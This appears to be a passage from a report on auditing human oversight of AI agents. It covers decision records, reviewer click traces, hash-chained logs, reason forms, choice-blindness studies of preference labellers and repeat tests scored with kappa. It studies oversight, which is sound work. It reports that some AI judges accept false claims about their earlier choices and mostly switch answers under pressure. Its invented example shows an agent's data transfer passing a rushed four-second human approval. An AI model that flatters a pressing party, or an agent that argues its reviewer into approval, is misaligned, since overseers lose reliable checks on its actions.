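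According to Janssen, a record needs two features to avoid this. The first is "typing", which assigns recorded events to the legal categories in the question. The second is whichever relation between events the answer depends on, such as whether one piece of data came from another or whether a permission was still valid when someone used it.

Suppose the question is whether protected data left the company, and the log contains only "14:02:12, file copied to storage account, permitted". This entry isn't enough to answer the question because it doesn't record whether the file contained protected personal data or whether the account was outside the company.

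The question "Was a human able to intervene?" is harder to answer, because the same log line is compatible with at least three histories. The agent may have waited for a reviewer who could refuse the request. The software may have approved the request itself, so that the reviewer's click merely acknowledged it. Or the reviewer may have had the power to refuse requests from some teams' agents but not this one. The reviewer could intervene only in the first case, so the log line is not enough to answer the question. Janssen states that the record must add who held authority at the decision point and whether that person had a usable window to intervene.

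With the fuller record in the table, an investigator could proceed as follows.

1. Find the last moment at which a refusal would have stopped the copy. Copying started at 14:02:12 and could not be undone, so the refusal had to come before then, or later if the agent was still waiting for an answer.
2. Find who could refuse this type of request at that moment. Reviewer 14 had held that authority since 3 March, and nobody had withdrawn it.
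3. Find when the reviewer could first see the request and how long the agent would have waited. The window ran from 14:02:07 to 14:32:07, although the reviewer used only four seconds of it.
4. Check that the refuse button worked. Earlier refusals that did stop an agent would be good evidence.

On these facts, a human was able to intervene, but would not have been if the agent had started copying at 14:02:05, before the request appeared.

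"Usable" is hard to judge. The reviewer had 47 requests with the same half-hour deadline, or about 38 seconds for each. That figure comes from the record, but someone still has to judge whether 38 seconds is enough. As applied here, the criterion also leaves out whether the reviewer could tell that anything was wrong. Gaube and colleagues' definition of effective oversight would cover this, because it requires understanding as well as control. If we considered only authority and time, the answer would be a confident "yes" even if the software had never shown the owner's name.

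The criterion is more useful for problems that span several decisions. Janssen describes two agents in one organisation. Agent A is allowed to read confidential files about a pending deal, and agent B is allowed to send messages to a trading desk, but it would be a serious breach if B's message contained information from A's files. A reviewer who sees the two requests an hour apart could sensibly approve both. An investigator could find the breach only with a record that traces the information from the files to the message. Janssen accepts that such tracing fails where nobody has instrumented the path, for instance when a person copies something from one screen to another.

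This criterion may be obvious, since a record has to contain the facts that an answer depends on. Janssen concedes that it may be trivial if the records companies already keep have both features. It is also only a necessary condition, so a record can meet it and still be incomplete or false. It is useful in practice as a test before an incident, when a company can write down the questions an investigator would ask and check whether two different answers could leave the same record.

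Janssen plans to test whether this matters to real investigators. Three panels of experts would get the same cases. The first would have only an action log, the second the log plus a graph showing where information came from, and the third a record with both the relations and the legal categories. The main measure is how many questions each panel resolves correctly. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, Janssen would regard the criterion as false or trivial in that setting. The July 2026 report gives the protocol but no results.

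### Clicks, scrolling and time

The "Action" field in the table includes a small interaction trace, a record of what a person did with the material before deciding. For an approval, this could be the panels they opened, the searches they ran and how far they scrolled. A debate judge's trace might show which passages they reread and when they changed their mind.

People who collect preference labels often keep or publish little about how each labeller decided. The public dataset that accompanies *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) stores each label as two conversations, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Suppose two labellers compare a pair of answers about stopping a blood-pressure drug, and both prefer the second. One looked up the drug and found a dangerous error in the first answer, while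 the other chose the second because it was shorter. Their labels would be identical in this format, so nobody could later tell which labeller had checked the facts.

Traces are better evidence that a reviewer didn't read something than that they did. If reviewer 14 never opened the "Details" panel, they did not read the owner's name there, although they might have known it from somewhere else. If they opened it for two seconds, they might have read the name or just looked for the button to close the panel.

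Timing has the same limitation. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), published by ProPublica, gives an example. Cigna, a US health insurer, used a system called PxDx to flag claims for tests and procedures that the company did not accept for the diagnosis given. Company doctors then signed off on the refusals in batches. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022 the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 refusals.

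ProPublica reported that laws and regulations in many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and that regulators expect the doctor to examine the patient's records. An average of 1.2 seconds per claim is strong evidence that doctors did not do this for most of the claims. They could have reviewed a few carefully, but not many, because the total time was about 100 hours, and spending two minutes on each of just 1% of the claims would have used all of it.

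Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews did not stop anyone from getting care, because they took place after treatment. It also described PxDx as a simple tool for matching codes. If so, doctors may have had very little to judge, which makes the speed less surprising. But this defence does not support a claim that a doctor reviewed each case, because it suggests that the code match determined the outcome and the doctor's signature added almost nothing.

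An investigator can compare the time a reviewer spent with the amount of material they had to read. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a person can read 16 words in four seconds. That might cover everything on the first screen of the storage request. But if a reviewer took four seconds to approve a 3,000-word script that an agent wanted to run, that would be strong evidence that the reviewer had not read it. The reviewer might still have been right to approve the script because they recognized it.

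A long review time proves much less. A request may stay open for 20 minutes because the reviewer was studying it or because they had stepped away. Review times also become less informative once they affect reviewers' pay or job security. If the desk disciplines anyone who approves a request in under 30 seconds, many reviewers will probably wait until just after 30 seconds to approve.

One sensible test in Colorado's rules, as Staney quotes them, is whether the decision-maker had the time reasonably necessary for a review. A company can partly answer this from its staffing. If the desk has ten reviewers who each work 140 hours a month, they average just over four minutes for each of the 20,000 requests. With one reviewer, the average would be 25 seconds. These averages don't show how anyone used the time, but a company would find it harder to fake its payroll than to make reviews look longer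 by keeping a browser tab open.

### What a tamper-evident log proves

After a leak, a company has a motive to alter its records to make itself look better. Many logging systems use hashes to make such changes detectable. A hash is a short string computed from data, and changing even one letter of the data produces a different string. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone later changes "approved" to "refused" in entry 500, its hash will no longer match the one stored in entry 501.

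A person who controls the entire log could get around this by recalculating every hash from entry 500 onward. To guard against this, the desk could send the latest hash to an outside auditor every evening. Anyone could then detect a change to an earlier entry by checking the log against the auditor's hash.

This is valuable, but it proves only that nobody altered the entries after that evening, not that they were true when the software wrote them. If a bug makes the software log "details viewed" every time a request appears, the chain will preserve those false entries. It also can't reveal an event that the software never logged, or whether a reviewer was paying attention. Janssen distinguishes a log's integrity from its ability to answer a question, and a vendor's promise of an "immutable audit trail" covers only integrity.

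Hash chains can also conflict with privacy, because nobody can delete personal data from a log that nobody can alter. One solution is to store the screen images outside the chain and include only a hash of each image combined with a random secret value. The desk can then delete an image and its secret when it no longer needs them, and the rest of the chain can still be verified.

### Practising the retrieval of old cases

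A company may not discover that it can't retrieve its records until a regulator or a court asks for them. Staney reports that under Colorado's rules, a company has 15 days to answer a rejected applicant who asks for more information. If the applicant asks for a human review, the company must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, without using AI. These deadlines leave little time to retrieve the records if the only engineer who understood the archive has left.

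Staff at the desk can practice retrieving records. Every three months, someone could pick ten closed cases at random, including some near the end of the retention period, and ask a colleague who did not build the system to retrieve the complete record of each. They would note how many records were complete and how long each took to retrieve.

Such a drill can uncover faults that nobody notices in daily work. The archived screen images may be in a format that current software can't open, or a departed reviewer's permissions may have been deleted with their account. Mismatched retention periods are another likely problem. If the desk deletes images after six months, the minimum for logs under the EU's Article 26, but keeps decisions for the three years Colorado requires, it will have approvals for two and a half years without any evidence of what people approved.

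Besides retrieving the files, the desk needs to check that they can be understood. It could give each one to a person who knows nothing about the case and ask whether the reviewer could have seen who owned the account, whether the reviewer could have refused, and which policy applied. If two people read the same file and disagree, or both answer that they can't tell, the record is missing something. This would be a small version of Janssen's planned experiment, and the desk could learn about its own records before the results are published.

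### What recording costs the reviewers

Detailed records create risks for the people in them. The screen images at the desk contain customers' data, so an archive that grows by 240,000 images a year could be a better target for a thief than the table that leaked. Blacking out the personal details would reduce the risk but could also remove what an investigator needs to see. The desk could instead encrypt the images and require two people and a stated reason to unlock one.

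Reviewers also lose privacy. A log of every pause and click can show who is slow after lunch, who is ill and who takes long breaks. Reviewers who expect their manager to read the log may protect themselves by refusing harmless requests or routinely opening every panel, which would make the log less informative and the work less pleasant.

European law limits some of this monitoring. The GDPR requires employers to collect only the personal data they need for their purpose. The AI Act classes AI systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance as high-risk, so a company that used AI to score its reviewers' traces could have to oversee the scoring system too. The Act also bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as video of their faces, except for medical or safety reasons.

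A webcam would probably add little. Video of the Uber test car's operator in Tempe was informative because it showed her looking away from the road. A reviewer has to look at the screen to press the button, and footage of someone facing a screen does not show whether they understood what was on it. For most requests, the desk can leave out continuous video and keystrokes, because it can learn nearly as much from the events tied to each decision, such as which panels the reviewer opened and when they answered.

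The desk should also decide in advance who may use the records and for what. If managers use the same records to investigate a leaked table and to rank reviewers by speed, reviewers will have a reason to shape what the log contains, and the next investigator will have worse evidence.

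## Whether recorded reasons explain the decision

A decision record can show that reviewer 14 approved the storage request in four seconds, but not why. The desk could also keep a deliberation record, which stores reasoning about a decision, such as written reasons, notes or discussion transcripts. Suppose reviewer 14 had typed "routine backup, destination looks fine". An investigator could read this as a description of what led to the approval or as a justification for it. A reason can justify a decision without having influenced it, so the investigator needs to know which reading they are relying on.

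### The stockings study and its critics

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the classic case against treating people's stated reasons as descriptions of how they decided. In one of its studies, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, said which was the best quality and explained their choice. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

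Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a judgment may be naming a plausible cause rather than remembering how they made it. In another of their studies, students read an extract from a novel. Of those whose version described a baby's messy crib, 86% said the description had increased the emotional impact, but it had made no detectable difference. Students who had read a version without the crib predicted much the same effect, so the first group's reports contained little that an outsider couldn't have guessed.

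On this theory, people give accurate reasons when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. Reviewers would therefore tend to record that an account belongs to a stranger if that caused their decision, but few would write that the request was the last one before lunch, even if that were the real cause.

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that critics of introspection confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes. A shopper might correctly remember comparing the pairs and liking the last one best, without knowing why it seemed best. That may be a good defense of introspection, but it doesn't much help an investigator, who usually wants to know the causes.

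*Verbal Reports as Data*, the reply by Ericsson and Simon (1980), is more useful in practice because it separates trustworthy reports from the rest. Ericsson and Simon argue that people can report what they are attending to, or have just attended to, because it is still in short-term memory. When asked about anything else, people infer an answer. Thoughts spoken during a task are therefore better evidence than explanations given afterwards. In one card-sorting experiment the paper cites, people said where they would put each card before placing it, and departed from what they had said on only 11 of 34,408 trials.

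Ericsson and Simon point out that many of the questions in the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed were asked after a delay, or asked for things participants could not have remembered. For example, a participant can't remember why they behaved differently from a group they never met. The stockings study arguably has the same problem, since the effect of position is visible only across many shoppers.

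More recent evidence is more favorable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or films, each described in a table of nine attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted their actual choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 is a perfect match. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices, and were paid more for accurate answers, estimated the weights less accurately than the participant did.

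The participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues also warn that influences may be harder to report when they aren't laid out in a table. A reviewer who sees a destination, an owner and a file size in labelled boxes can probably say which of them mattered, but may find it much harder to say what mattered after reading a forty-page transcript of a coding agent's session.

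### Choice blindness

Researchers can test reasons more directly by asking people to explain a choice they did not make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed the swap at the time on 46 of 354 such trials (13%). Independent raters found the reasons for swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real ones. Some people praised features that only the substituted face had. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

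In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the experiment to preference labels. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better answer in each pair. For ten of the pairs, they then saw a new page that showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", with a request for a reason. On four of these ten pages, the answer shown was the one they had rejected. The answer had no "A" or "B" label, and the other answer was no longer visible.

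Participants pointed out the swap on 18 of 200 trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never did. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

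Wu used AI models to sort the 200 justifications by which answer they described, then checked the results by hand.

| Category | Trials | Example | Value as evidence about the original choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" | The person remembers the choice |
| Recall | 69 | Praise for details about Columbus that only the chosen answer contained | The reason may well be the original one |
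| Accepted | 42 | Praise for a "clear list of steps" that only the rejected answer contained | The reason cannot explain the choice |
| Generic | 71 | "Good response. I like it" | None, because it would fit almost any answer |

In 42 cases, or 21%, people plainly justified a choice they hadn't made. In 69 others they missed or ignored the swap but described the answer they had really chosen, perhaps because they barely read the new page and wrote from memory. Those reasons could be good evidence, but someone reading a file of justifications would struggle to identify them, because the reasons on unreported swaps matched the genuine ones in length and in the time people took to write them.

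### Unnoticed swaps and wrong labels

Wu concludes that the labels themselves are less stable than developers assume. The swap experiment doesn't establish this.

Some participants noticed the swaps but did not report them at the time. Nine of Wu's participants reported no swaps during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice swaps they don't report. They ran laboratory experiments with 64 people, using colour photographs in one and faces in another. After revealing the trick, they asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs. Participants correctly identified 135 of the 206 swaps they had not reported, or about 66%. Many said they had thought they'd pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils had also widened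 at swapped pictures, a usual sign of surprise, whether or not they reported the swap.

The figure was 83% for the photographs but only 29% for the faces, and people who know about a trick can make lucky guesses about where it happened, so 66% is not a general rate of silent noticing. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports Johansson's view that interviews after the face study ruled out fear of speaking up. Both accounts could be right about their own experiments. A reviewer's failure to object is therefore weak evidence of what the reviewer noticed.

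Wu replies that it makes no difference whether a labeller silently notices the swap, because the label is corrupted either way. But in ordinary labelling nobody swaps the answers, and the software stores the label when the person clicks, before any page asks for reasons. Someone can add up a column of figures correctly and, a minute later, fail to notice that the total on the next page is wrong. Their sum is still correct, and missing the error suggests that they trusted the page or had forgotten the total.

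To find out whether the original labels were good, Wu would have needed to ask people to judge the same pairs again, or to compare their labels with reliable answers. The paper lists repeat tests as future work. It does report that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when tossing a coin would give about 50%. This is more worrying than the swaps, though it shows disagreement between people and not which of them was right. (Wu also measured how many wrong labels a reward model can absorb, which is a separate question.)

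The swap experiment is relevant to companies that use a confirmation page as a safeguard. If a software fault reversed some labels, and labellers then saw "You chose this answer" and wrote a reason, most of them would probably fail to catch the error.

### The same test on AI judges

A developer who distrusts human labellers could use language models to judge answers instead, so Wu ran a similar test on fifteen models from eight providers, using 200 pairs of answers. Each model chose one answer from a pair and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly told the model that it had chosen the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

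The models had an advantage over the people because they could reread their original choice and reasoning in the conversation. When Wu removed the reasoning and left only the choice, four models accepted false claims significantly more often, including DeepSeek-R1, which went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six remained nearly perfect, so Wu's summary that the models rely on "shallow text matching" is too strong for the group as a whole.

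Social pressure had a much larger effect. When the experimenter correctly stated the model's choice but called the other answer much better and asked it to reconsider, the median model switched answers 91.4% of the time (among thirteen models, excluding two for which a coding error spoiled this condition). These models are all older than the best ones of late 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to newer models. A developer collecting labels can avoid the problem by taking the judge's first answer and never arguing with it. An AI reviewer that approves an agent's requests would be harder to protect, because the agent can argue with it.

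### Ways of collecting reasons

The point at which a company asks its human reviewers for their reasons affects both the reasons they give and the decisions they make.

Thinking aloud captures what a reviewer attends to, in order. A reviewer might say "backup, forty megabytes, fine" and never mention the destination, which would be useful for the screen's designer to know. According to Ericsson and Simon, thinking aloud slows people slightly but shouldn't alter the course of their thinking, provided nobody asks them to explain themselves. The method fails when the work is hard, because people under a heavy mental load fall silent, and when the work is very familiar, because well-practised steps no longer pass through short-term memory. The firefighters who recognised a situation and acted at once might have had little to say. A reviewer who never mentions the destination may therefore still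 have considered it. The method is too slow for 20,000 requests a month, but designers could use a dozen recorded sessions to improve the screen for all of them.

Reasons written before the decision is final record the case a reviewer is prepared to make. They are also the most likely to change the decision, since a person who has to explain must look for information they might otherwise have skipped. This could help at the desk if it leads someone to open the "Details" panel. But it could also push reviewers toward whatever is easiest to put into words, and away from a justified unease like that of the neonatal nurses. Ericsson and Simon cite a study in which people who wrote their ideas down censored them more than people who spoke. A reviewer may also decide first and then write reasons to support the decision.

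Reasons written afterwards cannot affect the decision they describe, but they may affect the next one. Wu cites an experiment in which people who had accepted a swapped face preferred it in later choices. What written reasons capture also depends heavily on how long after the decision the reviewer writes them. A minute later, a reviewer may still remember looking for the owner's name, but after the leak they will know which answer would clear them. When reasons are optional, most people don't give any. In the human study for *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators comparing stories made 2,520 judgments and wrote 112 justifications. People probably don't choose at random which judgments to explain, so their comments are a poor guide to the judgments they left unexplained.

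An interview prompted by a recording also happens after the decision, but the investigator plays back the screen and asks what the reviewer was thinking at each point. Specific prompts can bring back memories that general questions miss. Ericsson and Simon describe studies in which people memorised lists of paired words, and an earlier list could help them learn a later one. When asked general questions at the end, people gave no sign of having used the earlier list. When two other researchers showed people each item again and asked what had come to mind, a majority reported using it.

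A reviewer who watches a recording of themselves skipping the "Details" panel may invent a sensible reason for skipping it instead of remembering the real one. Leading questions make this worse, because a question like "Did you consider who owned the account?" invites a yes. If the reviewer mentions the owner unprompted when asked "What were you thinking here?", that is much better evidence that they considered it. The investigator should start with the open question and, if possible, hold the interview before the reviewer learns how the case ended.

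Transcripts of group discussion record arguments that people made to each other, including objections that the final decision omits. Discussion can correct a mistake, as when one reviewer knows that the list of approved accounts is out of date. It can also lead everyone to defer to whoever spoke first or is most senior, and the transcript may not show this. Nisbett and Wilson describe a long series of experiments in which people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present. Participants denied that the other people had influenced them, no matter how the experimenters phrased the question. A group can limit the damage if each member records a decision before the discussion starts. Anyone can then see who changed their mind, and after which argument.

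### Reasons as justifications

Suppose reviewer 14 approved the request because they wanted to clear the queue, but wrote "the destination is on the list of approved accounts". The recorded reason is false as a description of what caused the approval, but it is still useful because anyone can compare the destination with the list. If the destination isn't on it, the investigator has found an error without having to work out why the reviewer approved the request.

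A written reason also commits the reviewer to a standard. A reviewer who refuses a transfer because "customer records may not leave the company without a manager's approval" has stated a rule that covers many other requests. If they allow a similar transfer the next day without that approval, a colleague can fairly ask what was different. The reviewer may have a good answer, or may have applied the rule only to agents from a team they dislike.

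Reasons matter most to the people affected by a decision. A job applicant told only that they were "not a good fit" has nothing to dispute. If the stated reason is that they have no forklift licence, and they do have one, they can send it in. Rights to contest a decision, such as those in the UK and Colorado, would be of little use without reasons that a person can answer. The applicant can show that the official reason is wrong without knowing every cause of the rejection.

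Checking each recorded reason against its file can miss serious inconsistencies between decisions. A recruiter might reject an applicant for a two-year break in employment that is real and relevant to the job, yet overlook equally long breaks in the records of applicants they like. Each written reason would pass the check, and the recruiter might sincerely believe all of them. Only a comparison of how the recruiter treated similar applicants would expose the inconsistency.

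### A reason form for the review desk

The desk would do better with a short form whose entries a colleague can check against the file than with a comment box, which would mostly collect remarks like "looks fine". This is how reviewer 14 might have completed the form for the storage request. Every entry is invented.

| Question | Reviewer's entry | How a colleague can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the destination account? | "Data platform team" | Look up the account, which belongs to a stranger |
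| Where did you find that? | "The agent's request" | Compare with the stored screen image and the panels opened |
| Which rule applies? | "Policy 12, rule 4: backups to company accounts" | Read that version of the rule and see whether it covers customer records |
| What counted against your decision? | "The file contains customer names" | Open the file and look for anything more serious |
| What fact would have changed your decision? | "An account outside the company" | Search the reviewer's other approvals for outside accounts |
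| How did you decide? | "Recognised it as routine" | Compare with the searches, clicks and messages in the record |

The reviewer types the owner's name instead of ticking a box marked "owner checked". Ericsson and Simon note that no researcher would ask people to raise a hand when they had solved a problem without also asking for the solution. The typed name is wrong, and the second entry, which records that the reviewer relied on what the agent said, helps to explain why. An investigator could act on that, for example by having the software look up the owner independently.

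A reviewer's answer about what would have changed the decision is weak evidence of their past thinking, because they may never have considered the question. The answer is more useful as a commitment that colleagues can compare with the reviewer's decisions in other cases. The last question should always include "recognised it as routine" as an acceptable answer, so that reviewers who decided by recognition can say so.

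At one minute per form, 20,000 forms would take about 333 hours a month, nearly a quarter of ten reviewers' working time. The desk could instead require the form for irreversible actions, all 600 refusals and a few hundred approvals chosen at random. For irreversible actions, the reviewer should complete the form before the approve button becomes active. For the random approvals, the form should appear without warning just after the decision, since a reviewer who expects it will probably look more carefully than usual.

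The software should leave the boxes empty. If the agent fills in the owner's name and the reviewer only confirms it, the entry records the agent's claim, which the desk already had in the original request.

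## Putting the same case to people again

A reason form records what reviewer 14 was willing to say about a decision, but not whether the reviewer would decide the same way again. The desk can test this by putting old requests back into the queue. Over many cases, it can estimate how much decisions depend on the request itself and how much on who received it and when.

### Running a repeat test

1. Pick cases at random from the reviewer's past decisions, then add extra refusals. A random 200 would contain only about six refusals, which is too few to learn much from. Leave out any request whose outcome the reviewer has heard about, such as the leaked table.
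2. Restore the information the reviewer originally had, using the stored screen image and the policy that applied at the time.
3. Hide which requests are repeats by giving them new reference numbers and dates and mixing them with new work. Reviewers can know that the desk runs such tests without knowing which requests belong to them. The software must also intercept the answers, or approving an old backup request will copy the records again.
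4. Set a delay. For routine checks of AI training labels, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 20 other items between the two showings, preferably with the repeat in a later session. For research they recommend one to two weeks.
5. If the task offers a choice between two answers, reverse their order in half of the repeats. A labeller who always picks the answer on the left will look perfectly consistent if the order never changes. Keeping the original order in the other half lets the desk separate the effect of position from other changes.
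6. Send each case to the original reviewer and to at least two people who have never seen it. None of them should know what the others decided.

Repeating cases can be inexpensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, 500 extra judgments at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project. Twenty repeats are enough to catch someone who answers at random, but too few for most other purposes. If a person agrees with themselves on 16 of 20 cases, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. And if the person refuses only 3% of requests, 20 randomly chosen repeats will probably include one refusal or none.

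### Memory and learning

Memory of the first decision inflates agreement, while anything the reviewer has learned since then lowers it. If a reviewer has learned that "backup" is sometimes a cover story and now decides differently, the test will count this improvement as an inconsistency. It will do the same if the reviewer is following a policy that has changed. A longer delay makes the reviewer less likely to remember the first decision, but allows more time for learning and policy changes.

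The fingerprint study by Ulery and colleagues gives some idea of how much the delay matters. During the first test, examiners sometimes saw the same crime-scene print twice, typically about a week apart. In 92.2% of these repeats, they made the same decision about whether the print was good enough to identify someone. After seven months the figure was 89.7%, so most of the inconsistency had already appeared within days. But fingerprints may be unusually hard to remember. A request to read the chief executive's email would be easier to remember, so the desk might return half of its repeats after a week and half after three months and compare the results.

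The direction of the changes also helps distinguish noise from learning or a new policy. Noise should turn about as many approvals into refusals as refusals into approvals, while learning or a new policy mostly shifts decisions one way. In the fingerprint study, 75 decisions moved from "useful only for ruling people out" to "good enough to identify someone", and 51 moved the other way. This looks like a slight loosening of standards on top of a larger amount of noise. The desk should make this comparison only on its randomly chosen cases, since adding extra refusals creates more opportunities for changes from refusal to approval.

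### Why 96% agreement can be weak

Suppose reviewer 14 judges 1,000 old requests again, with these invented results.

| | Approved in round 2 | Refused in round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in round 1 | 950 | 20 | 970 |
| Refused in round 1 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

The reviewer approved 97% of the 1,000 requests in each round and made the same decision on 96% of them, but repeated only 10 of the 30 refusals from the first round.

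The agreement is high mainly because approvals are common. If the reviewer had approved a random 97% of requests in each round, both decisions would have been approvals 0.97 × 0.97 = 94.09% of the time and refusals 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 94.2% agreement.

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that anyone could achieve above chance:

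kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Reviewer 14's kappa is (0.96 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418), or about 0.31. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A reviewer who approved half of all requests and had the same 96% agreement would score 0.92. For a reviewer who approved everything, chance agreement would be 100%, and the formula would divide zero by zero.

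Kappa is unstable when one answer is rare, which is the reason for adding extra refusals. In a test of 200 requests with six refusals in each round, repeating two of the refusals gives a kappa of 0.31, and repeating three gives 0.48. Suppose the desk returned 100 approvals and 100 refusals to reviewer 14, who repeated each kind at the same rate as before. About 98 approvals and 33 refusals would stay the same. Kappa would still be 0.31, but raw agreement would fall from 96% to 66%, although the reviewer hadn't changed.

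Ulery and colleagues use plain percentages as their main measure and report kappa separately, because correcting for chance requires assumptions about how randomness enters a decision. This concern is reasonable, since reviewers don't approve requests at random. Ulery and colleagues also give separate figures for each type of decision, which would be a good practice for the desk to copy. "Two thirds of this reviewer's refusals became approvals" is easier to act on than 96% agreement or a kappa of 0.31.

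### What repeat tests have found

In the fingerprint study, each examiner compared 25 pairs of prints for a second time. The researchers had chosen difficult pairs, so examiners would probably repeat more of their decisions on an easier mix. Examiners repeated 69% of their identifications on comparisons they had called difficult or very difficult, and 92% on the rest. Most changed decisions moved to or from "inconclusive", and they were concentrated on particular prints.

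These were largely the same prints on which examiners disagreed with one another. On 197 prints where the group had not been unanimous about whether the print was good enough to identify someone, an examiner repeated their own decision 83.3% of the time, while two different examiners agreed 75.2% of the time. Examiners therefore contradicted themselves about two thirds as often as they contradicted a colleague. Much of the apparent disagreement between experts arose because borderline prints were hard to put into a category. The desk could ask reviewers to mark requests they find hard and send those to a second person.

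Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised another design, the noise audit, in their 2021 book *Noise*. The audit gives the same cases to many people and measures how far their answers differ. In the best-known example, which Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem* dates to 2015, 48 underwriters at a large insurance company judged a series of cases. In remarks quoted by Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), Kahneman says the cases were realistic and routine for these specialists, and that the audit measured disagreement by dividing the difference between two randomly chosen underwriters' premiums by the average of those two premiums.

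strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021) reports that the median difference between underwriters' premiums was 55%, and that claims adjusters at the same company differed by 43%. If two underwriters' premiums averaged $10,000, a 55% difference would mean one set $7,250 and the other $12,750. When asked how much variation they expected in expert judgments, 828 executives in various industries gave a median answer of 10%. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes a similar audit at an investment firm, where analysts valuing one company from the same financial statements differed by 44% on average.

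The book divides noise into three kinds, all of which could occur at the desk. With level noise, one reviewer refuses 6% of requests and another 1%. With pattern noise, both refuse 3%, but one is strict about deletions and the other about data transfers. With occasion noise, a reviewer gives different answers to the same request on different days. An audit in which each person sees each case once can measure level noise, but it can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise. If a reviewer is unexpectedly strict about one transfer, only giving them the same case again can show whether they consistently hold that view or were just stricter that day.

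*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of whether people repeat their judgments of AI answers. Ten participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, the model had written one answer with access to personal details about the participant and the other without. Three days later, the participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68%). Agreement was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called an answer much better and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better.

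Weak preferences plausibly change more easily, but a gap of this size could be chance in a sample this small. The 58.6% is also a little better than it looks, because chance agreement may be below 50%. Participants in the main study answered "about the same" in 18% of the judgments the researchers kept. If the repeat offered that option too, someone answering at random at those rates would have matched an earlier preference only about 41% of the time. The slight preferences were therefore probably weak rather than meaningless, though the researchers still left them out when testing their model.

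Another small test gave much steadier results. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate pairs of AI answers from 1 to 5 for overall similarity, similarity of form and similarity of meaning. Each person saw three pairs again, in reverse order, after at least 12 other items. Across the 24 repeats, they gave the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning. No rating moved by more than one point.

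Part of the difference lies in the scoring. A move from 3 to 4 is a small change on a similarity scale, but an equally small change near the middle of a preference scale can switch the preferred answer. Staying within one point was also not a demanding standard, since different annotators' ratings were that close about 80% of the time. Annotators may also have remembered their earlier ratings, since only a dozen items separated the repeats.

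Delay alone can't explain the pattern, because the fingerprint examiners waited far longer than the people in the preference study and were more consistent. The task probably matters more. Fingerprint examiners are trained professionals and could answer "inconclusive". The similarity raters had a written definition for every point on the scale and three worked examples. People in the preference study chose which answer they would rather receive, and had to decide for themselves whether accuracy, length or a personal touch should count most. They might well have weighed these differently three days later.

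The desk therefore shouldn't treat 68% or 90% as a benchmark. It would learn more by repeating its own test every few months, with the same mix of cases and the same delay.

### Answers without a preference behind them

A changed answer can mean several things, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out which before training a model on the labels. They sort labellers' answers into four types. Most of their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100.

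- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view but must respond. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude such answers or give them less weight.
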